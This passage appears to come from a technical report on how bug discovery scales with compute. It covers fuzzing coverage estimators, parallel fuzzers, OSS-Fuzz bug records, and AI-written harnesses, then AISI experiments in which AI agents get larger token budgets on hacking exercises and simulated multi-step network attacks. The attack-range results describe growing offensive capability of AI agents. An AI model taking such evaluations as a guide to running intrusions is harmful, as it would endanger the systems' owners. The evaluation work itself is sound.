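Liyanage and colleagues tested seven such estimators. They first used five tiny programs for which longer fuzzing had stopped reaching anything new, so the true ceiling was known. After an initial period, six of the seven estimators came within 15% of that ceiling on average. They then ran AFL++, an improved version of AFL, on six real programs for a week, with 30 runs each. The table shows average coverage, measured in basic blocks, short stretches of code without branches.

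| Program | Covered after one day | Ceiling predicted after one day | Covered after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

In five of the six programs, coverage after a week was higher than the maximum that every estimator had predicted after a day. The worst case was ffmpeg, a program for processing video and audio. AFL++ added only 209 blocks between the third hour and the end of the first day, so the search looked almost finished, but it added more than 7,000 over the next six days.

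Part of the explanation could be that a greybox fuzzer's detection rates change as it learns. To remove this effect, the researchers simulated campaigns in which every block had a fixed chance of being hit, based on how often the real fuzzer had hit it. The estimates were still almost uninformative about the ceiling until the simulated search had used about a tenth of the effort needed to reach it. After that, they soon became accurate to within 3%. A tester can therefore estimate how much code remains to be reached only after most of the doublings are done.

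Fitting the curve more closely doesn't solve this problem. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, fitted six distributions to coverage data from seven programs. The best fit was the Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution, in which a few items are very common and many are rare, but its estimates of the ceiling were no more accurate than those of the ecological methods. The same caution applies to the first law, because a curve that closely fits past discoveries may still predict future ones poorly.

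*Reachable Coverage* found that the estimators come out too low on real programs, while Attanayake and colleagues describe them as often too high. Two published research plans propose ways to investigate the disagreement. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the estimates change when researchers group the inputs differently, which in theory should make no difference. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing fuzzers with and without coverage feedback, and testing the estimators on generated programs in which the amount of reachable code is known.

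### Predicting the next few doublings

Short-range forecasts have worked better. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues tried to predict how quickly a fuzzer would reach new code later in a campaign in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024). They used 30 week-long runs of AFL++ on each of five programs. On a log-log plot against time, the estimated rate fell approximately along a straight line.

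Lohn and Jackson used the same relation, t^−α, for bugs. The first law is the case where α is 1. A tester can estimate each program's α from the slope of its line.

Detection rates change during a campaign, which is again the difficulty. Liyanage and colleagues took many overlapping stretches of a run and shuffled the 15-minute intervals within each. A shuffled stretch resembles a run of a blackbox fuzzer with fixed rates, so the ecological formulas apply to it. They estimated the rate of new coverage from the number of blocks that the fuzzer had hit in only one interval, then extended a line through the estimates to predict later rates.

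On four of the five programs, this method's error was at most a tenth of the standard ecological method's, but it was still considerable. When the researchers used their method to predict when the rate would fall to a chosen threshold, the actual rate at the predicted time typically differed from the threshold by 37% to 143%, depending on the program.

The forecasts also covered only a short distance on the logarithmic axis. The longest extended a campaign by three times its current length, which is two doublings, whereas going from one machine to a thousand takes about ten. Ecologists are usually more cautious, and Böhme cites their advice to extrapolate to no more than twice the existing sample, or one doubling.

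Sudden jumps remain the hardest case, and few programs in the experiment could test it. The researchers left out ffmpeg because it has so many basic blocks that the week-long runs would have needed too much memory. There is no evidence that the method could have predicted ffmpeg's surge after the first day.

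## What is lost or gained when fuzzers really run in parallel

A discovery curve from one core is not enough to forecast what the next doubling of machines will find. Real machines repeat one another's work, receive new inputs late and compete for the same parts of the operating system, whereas Böhme and Falk's simulated fleets share inputs instantly and without overhead. Good coordination between real machines can also correct weaknesses in how a single fuzzer searches.

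### Separate and shared corpora

Böhme's "bad!" program shows how much sharing a corpus can matter. One greybox fuzzer needs about 10,240 inputs to spell the word one correct letter at a time. If 32 copies share a corpus, they all benefit as soon as one finds a correct letter, and each needs only about 320 inputs. If every copy keeps its own corpus, each must find all four letters itself. The search then ends when the first copy finishes, after about 2,500 inputs per copy on average, so the 32 machines are only about four times as fast as one.

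Copies of a fuzzer that keep separate corpora search independently, as blackbox fuzzers do. Running more copies raises the chance that one makes a lucky discovery, but none can build on what another has found.

Böhme and Falk checked this in a preliminary experiment with up to 32 fuzzers. Greybox fuzzers with separate corpora scaled little better than blackbox fuzzers, while those with a shared corpus did far better. Without sharing, coverage still rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, but much less steeply. The experiment measured coverage, not bugs.

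Zhou, Wang and colleagues provide a larger comparison in *UltraFuzz*. Their fuzzer, also called UltraFuzz, is based on AFL but puts each new input straight into a database that all the machines can read. They ran it on 16 programs for 24 hours and compared it with the same number of ordinary AFL copies that shared nothing. The table adds up the branches covered in all 16 programs, rounded to the nearest thousand.

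| Cores | Separate AFL copies | UltraFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 147,000 | 157,000 |
| 16 | 156,000 | 175,000 |
| 32 | 161,000 | 187,000 |
| 64 | 168,000 | 206,000 |

Each doubling added about 7,100 branches for the separate copies and 16,100 for UltraFuzz. Sharing may not explain the whole difference, because UltraFuzz also chooses inputs differently. Two video programs account for about 60% of the gap at 64 cores.

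The same study shows how much work separate copies duplicate. Eight copies running for 24 hours, a total of 192 core-hours (cores multiplied by hours), covered fewer branches than one AFL copy running alone for 128 hours, which covered about 153,000 branches.

### Contention inside one machine

Fuzzers on the same computer can slow one another down even when they are testing different inputs. AFL has the operating system create a fresh copy of the target program for every input, and it also creates and reads many small files. Both operations change records that all the cores share, so cores often have to wait for one another. In AFL's parallel mode, each AFL instance also searches the other instances' folders for new inputs and reruns them to see whether they are useful. The total work of this checking grows faster than the number of instances.

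Xu, Kashyap and colleagues (2017), in *Designing New Operating Primitives to Improve Fuzzing Performance*, measured how AFL scales by fuzzing a JPEG library on a 120-core machine. The number of inputs AFL ran per second stopped rising at 15 cores, began to fall at 30 and had collapsed by 120. They attributed the slowdown of about 24 times to copying the target program (a factor of six), file operations (a factor of two) and the exchange of inputs (a factor of two). If they measured the slowdown against perfect scaling, the 120 cores together ran about five times as many inputs per second as a single core.

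Much of this loss was avoidable. Xu and colleagues replaced the general-purpose copying operation with one that restores the target to a saved state, kept most files in memory, and let fuzzers read one another's coverage records without rerunning the inputs. On 120 cores, the modified AFL ran between 6 and 29 times as many inputs per second as the original on nine programs, and on five of them its throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of cores. On 30 cores, a more common size for a server, the largest speedup was 7.7 times. LibFuzzer, which doesn't need to copy the target for each input, gained only 10% to 30% on most programs.

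These tests each ran for five minutes on a single large machine and measured speed, not bugs found. Spreading the same number of cores over several computers reduces contention, as does leaving some cores idle. *UniFuzz* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the UltraFuzz paper, reports that in some cases 128 fully occupied cores did worse than 64 working cores with another 64 left idle.

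### Dividing the work

Sharing a corpus doesn't prevent two copies from mutating the same input in similar ways. The UltraFuzz study tested AFL's parallel mode on up to 16 cores, with the same total core-hours as a single AFL copy. The parallel copies covered less code on almost all of the 16 programs. They spent only about 1.4% of their time on anything other than fuzzing, so waiting explains little of the drop in coverage. The study attributes the drop to slow, incomplete sharing, which left the copies generating redundant inputs.

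PAFL, another parallel fuzzer, reduces duplicated work by dividing the program's branches into groups and assigning each group to one copy. The division is fixed, so some copies can have too little useful work while others have too much. In the UltraFuzz tests, PAFL covered less code than a single AFL copy on almost all programs.

UltraFuzz uses one core as a scheduler, which keeps a ranked queue of inputs and assigns work during the run. Whenever a fuzzing core is about to finish a task, it requests another and receives an input and the number of times to mutate it. Some cores temporarily switch from fuzzing to removing duplicates when new inputs arrive faster than the scheduler can check them. This coordination took about 1.3% of the available time on 128 cores and 12.5% on eight cores, almost entirely because one of the eight was the scheduler.

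Fuzzers that exchange inputs on a fixed schedule search with an outdated strategy if they exchange too rarely and have enormous overhead if they exchange too often, according to Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) in *µFUZZ*. Cores can also sit idle while they wait for files. µFUZZ therefore splits the fuzzer into separate services instead of running many copies of a program designed for one core. Chen and colleagues report that it found 11 new bugs in well-tested programs. This is evidence that better parallel design can find bugs, but a count from one system doesn't show how the number of bugs found changes as cores are added.

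### The claim of faster-than-linear speed

Zhou and colleagues compared UltraFuzz on n cores for one hour with ordinary AFL on one core for n hours. UltraFuzz's average coverage rose from 0.99 times AFL's at eight core-hours to 1.06 times at 128, which they call "super-linear acceleration". This is surprising because the two should do equally well if sharing between cores were instant and had no overhead, and any overhead should put UltraFuzz behind.

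Each experiment was run ten times, and UltraFuzz's lead over the single core was statistically significant on eight of the 16 programs. The totals below come from the published coverage figures and ratios, so the AFL totals are approximate.

| Core-hours | AFL, one core | UltraFuzz, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 111,000 | 108,000 |
| 16 | 124,000 | 122,000 |
| 32 | 138,000 | 137,000 |
| 64 | 148,000 | 151,000 |
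| 128 | 153,000 | 162,000 |

A 6% lead in coverage represents a lot of work late in a campaign. Interpolating between the table's rows gives roughly 73 core-hours for UltraFuzz to match what AFL covered in 128. By the end of the hour, UltraFuzz had also covered code that AFL had not reached in 128 hours.

The evidence on bugs points the same way but is weaker. UltraFuzz found 20 vulnerabilities, including 14 that the single AFL core missed. AFL found 10, including four that UltraFuzz missed. Two-thirds of the 24 vulnerabilities were in one program, gnuplot, and the study gives no bug counts for different numbers of cores. It therefore supports the claim that UltraFuzz found more bugs in these tests, but not that its advantage in bugs grows with the number of cores.

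UltraFuzz probably has the advantage because it happens to avoid weaknesses in how ordinary AFL works through its queue. Parallel hardware can't be the whole reason, since one core could, in principle, take turns running all 128 copies and get the same results after 128 hours.

The study identifies two such weaknesses. AFL doubles the number of mutations it gives an input when that input leads to a new path through the code. If two stored inputs would both lead to the same path, a single core doubles the number only for the first one it tries, while two cores working at once can double it for both. In a test on the program readelf, UltraFuzz made 1,501 of these doublings, compared with 544 for AFL. Turning the doubling off cut UltraFuzz's coverage by about 4% to 5%.

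A single core can also get stuck on a slow or unproductive input while the rest of the queue waits. In a fleet, the other cores continue. This may help explain why UltraFuzz ran 38% more inputs than AFL, on average, at 128 core-hours. A better single-core scheduler could probably achieve some of both gains.

Zhou and colleagues think the advantage fades as a search nears saturation. They chose large programs and short campaigns so that plenty of code remained to be found.

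### Combining different fuzzers

The fleets discussed so far run many copies of one fuzzer. An ensemble runs several different fuzzers on the same program and passes useful inputs between them. EnFuzz, a 2019 system, combines AFL, two AFL variants that choose inputs differently, and QSYM, which uses symbolic execution. QSYM might work out the exact number that a program checks for, and the other fuzzers could then mutate the input it produces to explore the code behind the check.

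Different fuzzers can be worth combining even if they share nothing. Suppose fuzzer X has a 90% chance of finding bug A and a 1% chance of finding bug B, and fuzzer Y has the opposite chances. Two copies of X find 1.01 bugs on average, because the second copy mostly finds A again, while one copy of each finds 1.80. If the chances were instead 10% and 0.1%, two copies of X would find 0.19 bugs and the mixed pair 0.20. Variety therefore helps most when each fuzzer has already found most of the bugs that are easy for it.

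The measured gain depends on the baseline. In the UltraFuzz study, EnFuzz, which combines different fuzzers, covered about as much code as a single AFL core given the same core-hours. AFL's parallel mode, which runs identical copies, usually covered less. But EnFuzz, PAFL and AFL's parallel mode all found the same four vulnerabilities, while the single core found ten. The comparison may understate what EnFuzz can do, because Zhou and colleagues couldn't get the original to work for the 2020 experiments and wrote their own version.

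Mixing different fuzzers is more like changing the search method than adding machines, because a mix can find bugs that copies of a single fuzzer have no chance of finding, however many run. Whether different AI models complement one another in the same way depends on how often they find the same bugs.

### How overhead changes the scaling laws

How an overhead affects the discovery curve depends on whether it grows with the fleet. If it halves the fleet's speed regardless of size, the fleet loses one doubling of effort. At the rate in Böhme and Falk's experiments, the fleet would then find about one fewer vulnerability across the 25 programs. Even the 24-fold slowdown that Xu and colleagues measured amounts to only 4.6 doublings, or about four vulnerabilities at the same rate. A large drop in inputs per second can therefore mean only a few missed bugs, for the same reason that a large increase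 finds only a few more.

An overhead that grows with the fleet is more serious because it lowers the yield of every further doubling. If doubling the machines raises useful effort by only 41%, it takes two doublings of the machines to double the effort, so the yield per doubling is halved. Once throughput stops rising, as it did at 15 cores in the JPEG test, additional cores add nothing. Both the first law, on new discoveries, and the second, on speed, overestimate what such a fleet gains from more machines.

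The laws also assume a fixed fuzzer, so they leave out gains from a better queue or from running different fuzzers together. *UniFuzz* suggested in 2020 that its faster-than-linear results might threaten the first law, but *UltraFuzz* accepts that the law still applies. The one-hour results in *UltraFuzz* support that view. Each doubling from eight to 128 cores added a roughly constant or smaller number of new branches (about 14,000, 15,000, 14,000 and 11,000). These runs used real machines, so the results include all their overheads.

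## Records from services that fuzz continuously

The experiments so far tested programs that did not change. Services that fuzz the same projects for years record far more bugs, but in software that changes daily. In their records, the rate of discovery falls sharply soon after a project joins and then levels off well above zero, because developers keep adding bugs.

### How OSS-Fuzz works

Google built ClusterFuzz, the system that runs its fuzzers, for the Chrome browser, and by 2019 was running it on more than 25,000 cores (Google, 2019). OSS-Fuzz, launched in 2016, offers the same system free to open-source projects and, according to Google, ran on 100,000 virtual machines by February 2023. In *ClusterFuzz*, Arya (2019) lists only two jobs that the system leaves to people: writing harnesses and fixing bugs.

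OSS-Fuzz normally builds the latest version of each project once a day, and ClusterFuzz fuzzes it. When an input crashes the program, ClusterFuzz checks whether it already knows the bug, shrinks the input and reruns it on older versions to find when the bug entered the code. It then files a private report to the project's developers and later checks that their fix works. The report becomes public after the fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first (Google, *Architecture*). In July 2026 Google also began attaching AI-written patches to some reports (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

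Google's *OSS-Fuzz* lists the latest official totals, from May 2025, as more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. The vulnerability total was about 8,900 in February 2023, so it grew by roughly 150 a month after that, compared with 120 a month before. Google was also adding projects and harnesses, so the faster growth doesn't show that fuzzing avoided diminishing returns.

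Studies of these records usually measure effort in sessions, each roughly one day of fuzzing for one project. The ten-minute session length given in some papers is actually the default setting of CIFuzz, a companion tool for checking code changes. A hundred thousand machines shared among a thousand projects would average a hundred per project, but Google doesn't publish the processor time each project receives. A count of sessions therefore measures how long a project has been in the service, not how much computation it has used.

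### What happens after a project joins

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects, each with at least 365 coverage reports. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which that session found at least one bug that developers later fixed.

| Session | Projects in which it found a bug |
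|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions, up to the 2,263rd (median) | 2.19% |

The paper's conclusion says that the rate settles at around 5%, but its results put the later rate at less than half that.

Theory predicts the early drop for a program that has never been fuzzed, but not the later plateau. If the program stayed the same and each doubling of effort found the same number of bugs, the rate would fall roughly in proportion to 1/t, from 4.9% at session 26 to about 0.13% at session 1,000. The recorded rate is about 17 times that.

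New code is the likely reason. *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) found that 77% of 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs were regressions, meaning bugs that could be traced to the code change that introduced them. The share rose from 20% of the first bugs reported in a project to 92% after a few hundred reports. At first, the service mostly finds bugs that were there when the project joined, and later it mostly finds bugs that developers have just added.

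Zhu and Böhme describe an initial burst of two to three reports a day, followed by a steady three to four a week. That weekly rate is too high for a typical project and probably reflects large, busy ones. At a rate of 2.19% per session, a project would have one session that finds a bug every six or seven weeks. The plateau that Shirai and colleagues found may not hold for all projects, since only the oldest have reached 2,000 sessions and these may differ from the rest. Still, both studies found a burst followed by a steady rate.

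If developers add bugs at a steady rate, extra machines find each bug sooner but don't permanently raise the number found per week. Suppose developers add two bugs a week and the service takes three weeks, on average, to find each one. About six bugs are then waiting to be found at any time. Doubling the machines halves the wait and leaves about three. The service finds a few extra bugs during the change, then goes back to two a week, because it can't keep finding bugs faster than developers add them.

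More machines find bugs like these sooner and leave fewer undiscovered at any moment, but they find hardly any more of them in the long run. The lasting increase in bugs found comes from those so rare that a smaller fleet would not have found them before developers replaced the code.

### How soon the service finds new bugs

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020. The median bug was reported five days after the code change that introduced it. The median was 0.6 days for bugs that crashed the program so often that they blocked further fuzzing, and 32 days for bugs that made a program run too long on some inputs.

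The paper concludes that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, as they would if all bugs shared one detection rate. But its evidence is a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁸, and such a small p-value is evidence against the proposed distribution. A mixture of very different detection rates, with many short waits and some extremely long ones, would better fit both the theory and the differences between types of bug.

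*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) is much less encouraging. It analysed 44,102 reports and found a median of 324 days between a bug's introduction and its fix. Developers typically fixed bugs about two days after detection, so nearly all of that time passed before the service found them.

Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Ding and Le Goues measured bugs for which ClusterFuzz had identified a range of possible introduction dates, and they counted from the end of that range. Bugs that had been in the code for years before a project joined would lengthen the average wait if a study could trace them. Both medians also leave out every bug the service has never found, so neither estimates how long a typical bug survives.

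Discovery within a project is also uneven. Ding and Le Goues plotted cumulative bug counts for projects with more than 200 bugs and found that many had long, slow periods interrupted by sudden bursts.

### Coverage and finds

Shirai and colleagues also report that coverage rises steadily with the number of sessions, and that the rise looks linear rather than logarithmic. They base this on the median coverage across all projects at each session number, which has a rank correlation of 0.962 with session number.

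Within individual projects, however, the median correlation is 0.006, so the typical project shows no consistent trend. The overall rise may come largely from a change in the sample, if projects with long records tend to have better coverage. A rank correlation also can't show whether growth is linear or logarithmic, because it measures only whether the numbers rise together.

Coverage in these reports is the percentage of a growing codebase that the fuzzers execute. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the correlation was −0.99 over 2,247 reports. The fuzzers executed about the same number of lines throughout, but developers kept adding code, so the percentage fell.

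Day-to-day changes in coverage are more informative. For 5,465 bug reports, the researchers could match the exact version of the code to a coverage report and see whether coverage had changed.

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Fuzzing found bugs more often when coverage rose or fell than when it stayed steady. More fuzzing can explain a rise, but it can't easily explain a fall, which Shirai and colleagues attribute to large changes in the code. The table is therefore consistent with many of the bugs coming from new code. It doesn't show that raising coverage would itself reveal more bugs, since a change to the program can both alter coverage and introduce a bug.

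### Why these records don't give a yield per doubling

ClusterFuzz gives more machines to harnesses that are still reaching new code, as Ding and Le Goues point out. A project with many undiscovered bugs may therefore get more machines because fuzzing it is already productive. Comparing projects that received a lot of machine time with those that received little could then make the machines look more effective than they are.

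Fixes also distort the record. A fix removes a bug from the pool, but it may also open up code that the crash had kept the fuzzer from reaching. Of the 16,211 bugs that ClusterFuzz checked for this problem, 11% were blocking further fuzzing. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these, compared with four for other bugs. Some of the flat stretches and bursts may therefore reflect when developers fixed bugs.

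To measure the yield per doubling, Google would have to randomly assign different numbers of machines to comparable harnesses and count the new bugs found over the same period. The existing records can show how long bugs go undetected and when discoveries slow down, but they can't separate the effect of the number of machines from everything else that changed.

### What extra sessions cost

Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) used OSS-Fuzz records in *Raise or Check?* to study when extra fuzzing of a project is worthwhile. Their system, RAISE, estimates each day whether the latest code changes introduced a vulnerability, and schedules a batch of extra fuzzing sessions if the risk looks high. In data covering 15 projects and 968 vulnerabilities, developers introduced a vulnerability on only 2.28% of days. The best model flagged about two-thirds of those days, but only about 6% of its warnings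 were correct.

The researchers compared five ways of choosing the size of the batch.

| How the strategy sets the batch | Extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found | Sessions per vulnerability | Batches that found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on lines changed | 11,084 | 121 | 92 | 1.72% |
| Regression on all available measures | 18,861 | 107 | 176 | 2.34% |
| Median number needed in other projects | 35,925 | 209 | 172 | 2.32% |
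| That median, adjusted for the size of the change | 38,334 | 213 | 180 | 2.32% |
| Random number from the middle half of past cases | 188,985 | 278 | 680 | 2.78% |

Four strategies took between 92 and 180 sessions per vulnerability, and the random one took 680. The success rate of about 2% applies to whole batches. The yield per session ranges from about 1.1% for the most efficient strategy to 0.15% for the random one.

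These rows compare different strategies, so they are not points on a discovery curve, which would require testing one strategy with several budgets. The second strategy used 70% more sessions than the first and found fewer vulnerabilities, which could not happen if they differed only in total effort. The random strategy used five times as many sessions as the median strategy and found a third more vulnerabilities. That result is consistent with diminishing returns, but it also reflects how each strategy distributed its sessions.

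The study also simulated the extra fuzzing rather than running it. Kato and colleagues assumed that if OSS-Fuzz had found a vulnerability 20 days after developers introduced it, a batch of 20 extra sessions would have found it immediately and a batch of 19 would have missed it. The data included only vulnerabilities that the regular service eventually found, so the cost per vulnerability is the cost of finding it sooner.

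Even that estimate may be too low. The service found 16.1% of the vulnerabilities, about 156, on the day developers introduced them. The scoring rule would apparently credit the smallest batch with any of these if the model flagged that day. The strategy that used the fewest resources found only 121 in total, so many of its successes could be bugs that the ordinary session caught anyway.

### What restarts a flat curve

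New code can lead an unchanged fuzzing setup to find bugs again. Görz, Schilling and colleagues followed 342 OSS-Fuzz projects in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2026) and found that old harnesses generally kept most of their coverage and continued to find bugs.

About 5% of harnesses, however, lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, often because developers had added features or input checks that the harness couldn't get past. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, discovered in 2024 that they had accidentally cut their fuzzing coverage drastically. In a case like that, the fuzzer may find fewer bugs because it no longer reaches the code, and adding machines would do little to help.

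A new harness can reach code that the old ones never did. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes using a language model to write harnesses, fix those that failed to compile, run them briefly to catch obvious mistakes, and judge whether each crash came from the project or the harness. The new harnesses covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

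AI-generated harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, and had probably been there for two decades. Google believes that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it, so running them on more machines would not have helped, as with the SQLite bug that Big Sleep found.

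In cJSON, a small data-format library, an AI-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that already had its own harness. Executing a line once doesn't test it with every setting or in every program state, so a second harness for the same code can be useful even if it executes no new lines.

The 26 vulnerabilities amount to about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines, or one for every ten projects with improved coverage. Google thought its results probably included more. It didn't report how much computing the new harnesses used or compare them with new harnesses written by people. The case is strong evidence that changing the harness can restart a search, but it provides little evidence of how much of the gain depended on AI.

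Some projects have had little fuzzing despite years in OSS-Fuzz. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for seven years. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. GitHub also describes DjVuLibre, a vulnerable document library that shipped with a popular PDF viewer but was missing from the OSS-Fuzz build.

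New bug detectors can reveal bugs in code that the fuzzer already reaches. If the stored corpus already contains an input that triggers such a bug without causing a crash, a new detector can report it almost at once. Google extended its detectors beyond memory corruption in 2022, after work in 2021 on catching Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library.

How quickly a bug is found also depends on how much fuzzing its detector gets. ClusterFuzz gives the sanitizers for memory errors priority over the one that catches faulty arithmetic. Ding and Le Goues suggest this may partly explain why integer overflows took a median of 12 days to find and memory leaks took 1.8 days.

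Fuzzers cannot find some bugs even with the right harness and detector, because they limit the size of each input and how long each run can last. GitHub cites a flaw in libxml2 that needs an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL's limit is one megabyte. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically stop a run after a fraction of a second.

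## Experiments that gave AI agents larger budgets

Unlike a fuzzer, an AI agent can spend hours pursuing one idea. In most tests, the agent has to stop when its token budget runs out. Several groups have raised that budget to see how much more agents achieve, mostly on tasks with one known goal that the agent either reaches or doesn't. A larger experiment, run mainly in September 2026, let agents search for as many unknown bugs as they could find.

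### Set tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the security company Irregular on private sets of hacking exercises. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on runs of up to 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, and in each turn the model acts and sees the result. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow, while older models gained less.

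Each doubling of the token budget increased the agents' success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

AISI's researchers later included these exercises in a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested ten models on 71 tasks, with five runs per task, and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, a model counted as improving even if the last doubling of the token budget added only 0.3 percentage points.

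AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why the curves rise so steadily. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so larger budgets let agents complete longer tasks. The score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget if each doubling of task length contains about the same number of tasks. Böhme and Falk's straight line similarly requires the same number of bugs in each halving of the detection rate. The slope then depends partly on which tasks the testers chose, so it can't predict how many bugs an agent would find in a real program.

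A model also appears much more capable with a larger budget. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, a leading model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours.

AISI saw similar growth on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack in many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the gain averaged at most about 18% of the starting score per doubling.

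Newer models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Neither completed the whole attack. AISI later reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten.

### One long run or several fresh ones

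Someone with 50 million tokens can use them all on one run or divide them among several runs that each start from scratch. To inform this choice, AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost fell as the budget per run grew, then rose again. Very short runs end before the agent can finish, and very long ones mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

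The invented figures below show how such a U-shaped curve affects the choice. They assume that every run uses its full budget.

| Tokens per run | Chance that one run succeeds | Tokens per success | Chance of a success from 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 250 million | 18% |
| 10 million | 10% | 100 million | 41% |
| 25 million | 16% | 156 million | 29% |
| 50 million | 20% | 250 million | 20% |

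A single run is most likely to succeed with 50 million tokens, but five runs of 10 million tokens are together about twice as likely to produce a success. The 10-million-token length also has the lowest cost per success.

A success rate that keeps rising with the logarithm of the budget is therefore not a reason to prefer long runs. The number of tokens used per success is lowest when the success rate is about 1.4 times the gain from each doubling of the budget. An agent that gains five percentage points per doubling reaches that point at a success rate of 7%, after which additional tokens would be better used on a new run.

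This calculation applies to a single task, and an average over many tasks can be misleading. No model that AISI tested completed the corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so splitting 50 million tokens into five runs of 10 million each would probably have produced five failures.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. At the largest budgets, the ten runs did better on average on all five, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The largest gains were on medical and general-knowledge questions. On tasks that required tools, as bug hunting does, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the tested range, which was 23 to 30 million tokens for a set of software repairs. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on 12 hard mathematics problems the three newest did worse with ten runs than with one.

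The best number of runs can also lie in between. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 optimisation problems, where each solution gets a score that the agent can keep improving. They compared the agents' progress with what independent attempts would achieve. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). A side that makes twice as many attempts as the other therefore wins two times out of three, however many the other makes.

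At small budgets, several agents gained more from additional tokens than this benchmark, but at the largest budgets all four gained less. On one shape-packing problem, the change came at about 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues then divided 100 million tokens among different numbers of sessions. Three sessions did better than one or ten, and the differences in rating imply that they would win about 82% of comparisons with one long session and 89% with ten short ones.

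Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then has increasing difficulty abandoning it. An agent that settles on the wrong hypothesis about a bug could have the same problem. However, these experiments didn't test security tasks, so the best number of sessions may be different for those tasks.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Researchers had already studied the extreme case of many short, independent attempts, using much weaker models. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. Each doubling of the number of attempts added about five to six percentage points.

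If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts per fault would have solved 58% of them. Reaching that share took about 250 attempts per fault because the chance varied so much between faults.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this variation does to the average. For any one problem, the chance that k independent attempts all fail falls exponentially as k grows, just as it does for a fuzzer looking for a single bug. But averaged over many problems, it often falls much more slowly, as a power law:

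share of problems unsolved ∝ k^−b

With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of unsolved problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern appears when the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p. There must be enough very hard problems to keep the average failure rate up after the model has solved the rest. As b approaches zero, each range from p/2 to p contains about the same number of problems, which gives the straight line in Böhme and Falk's simulation.

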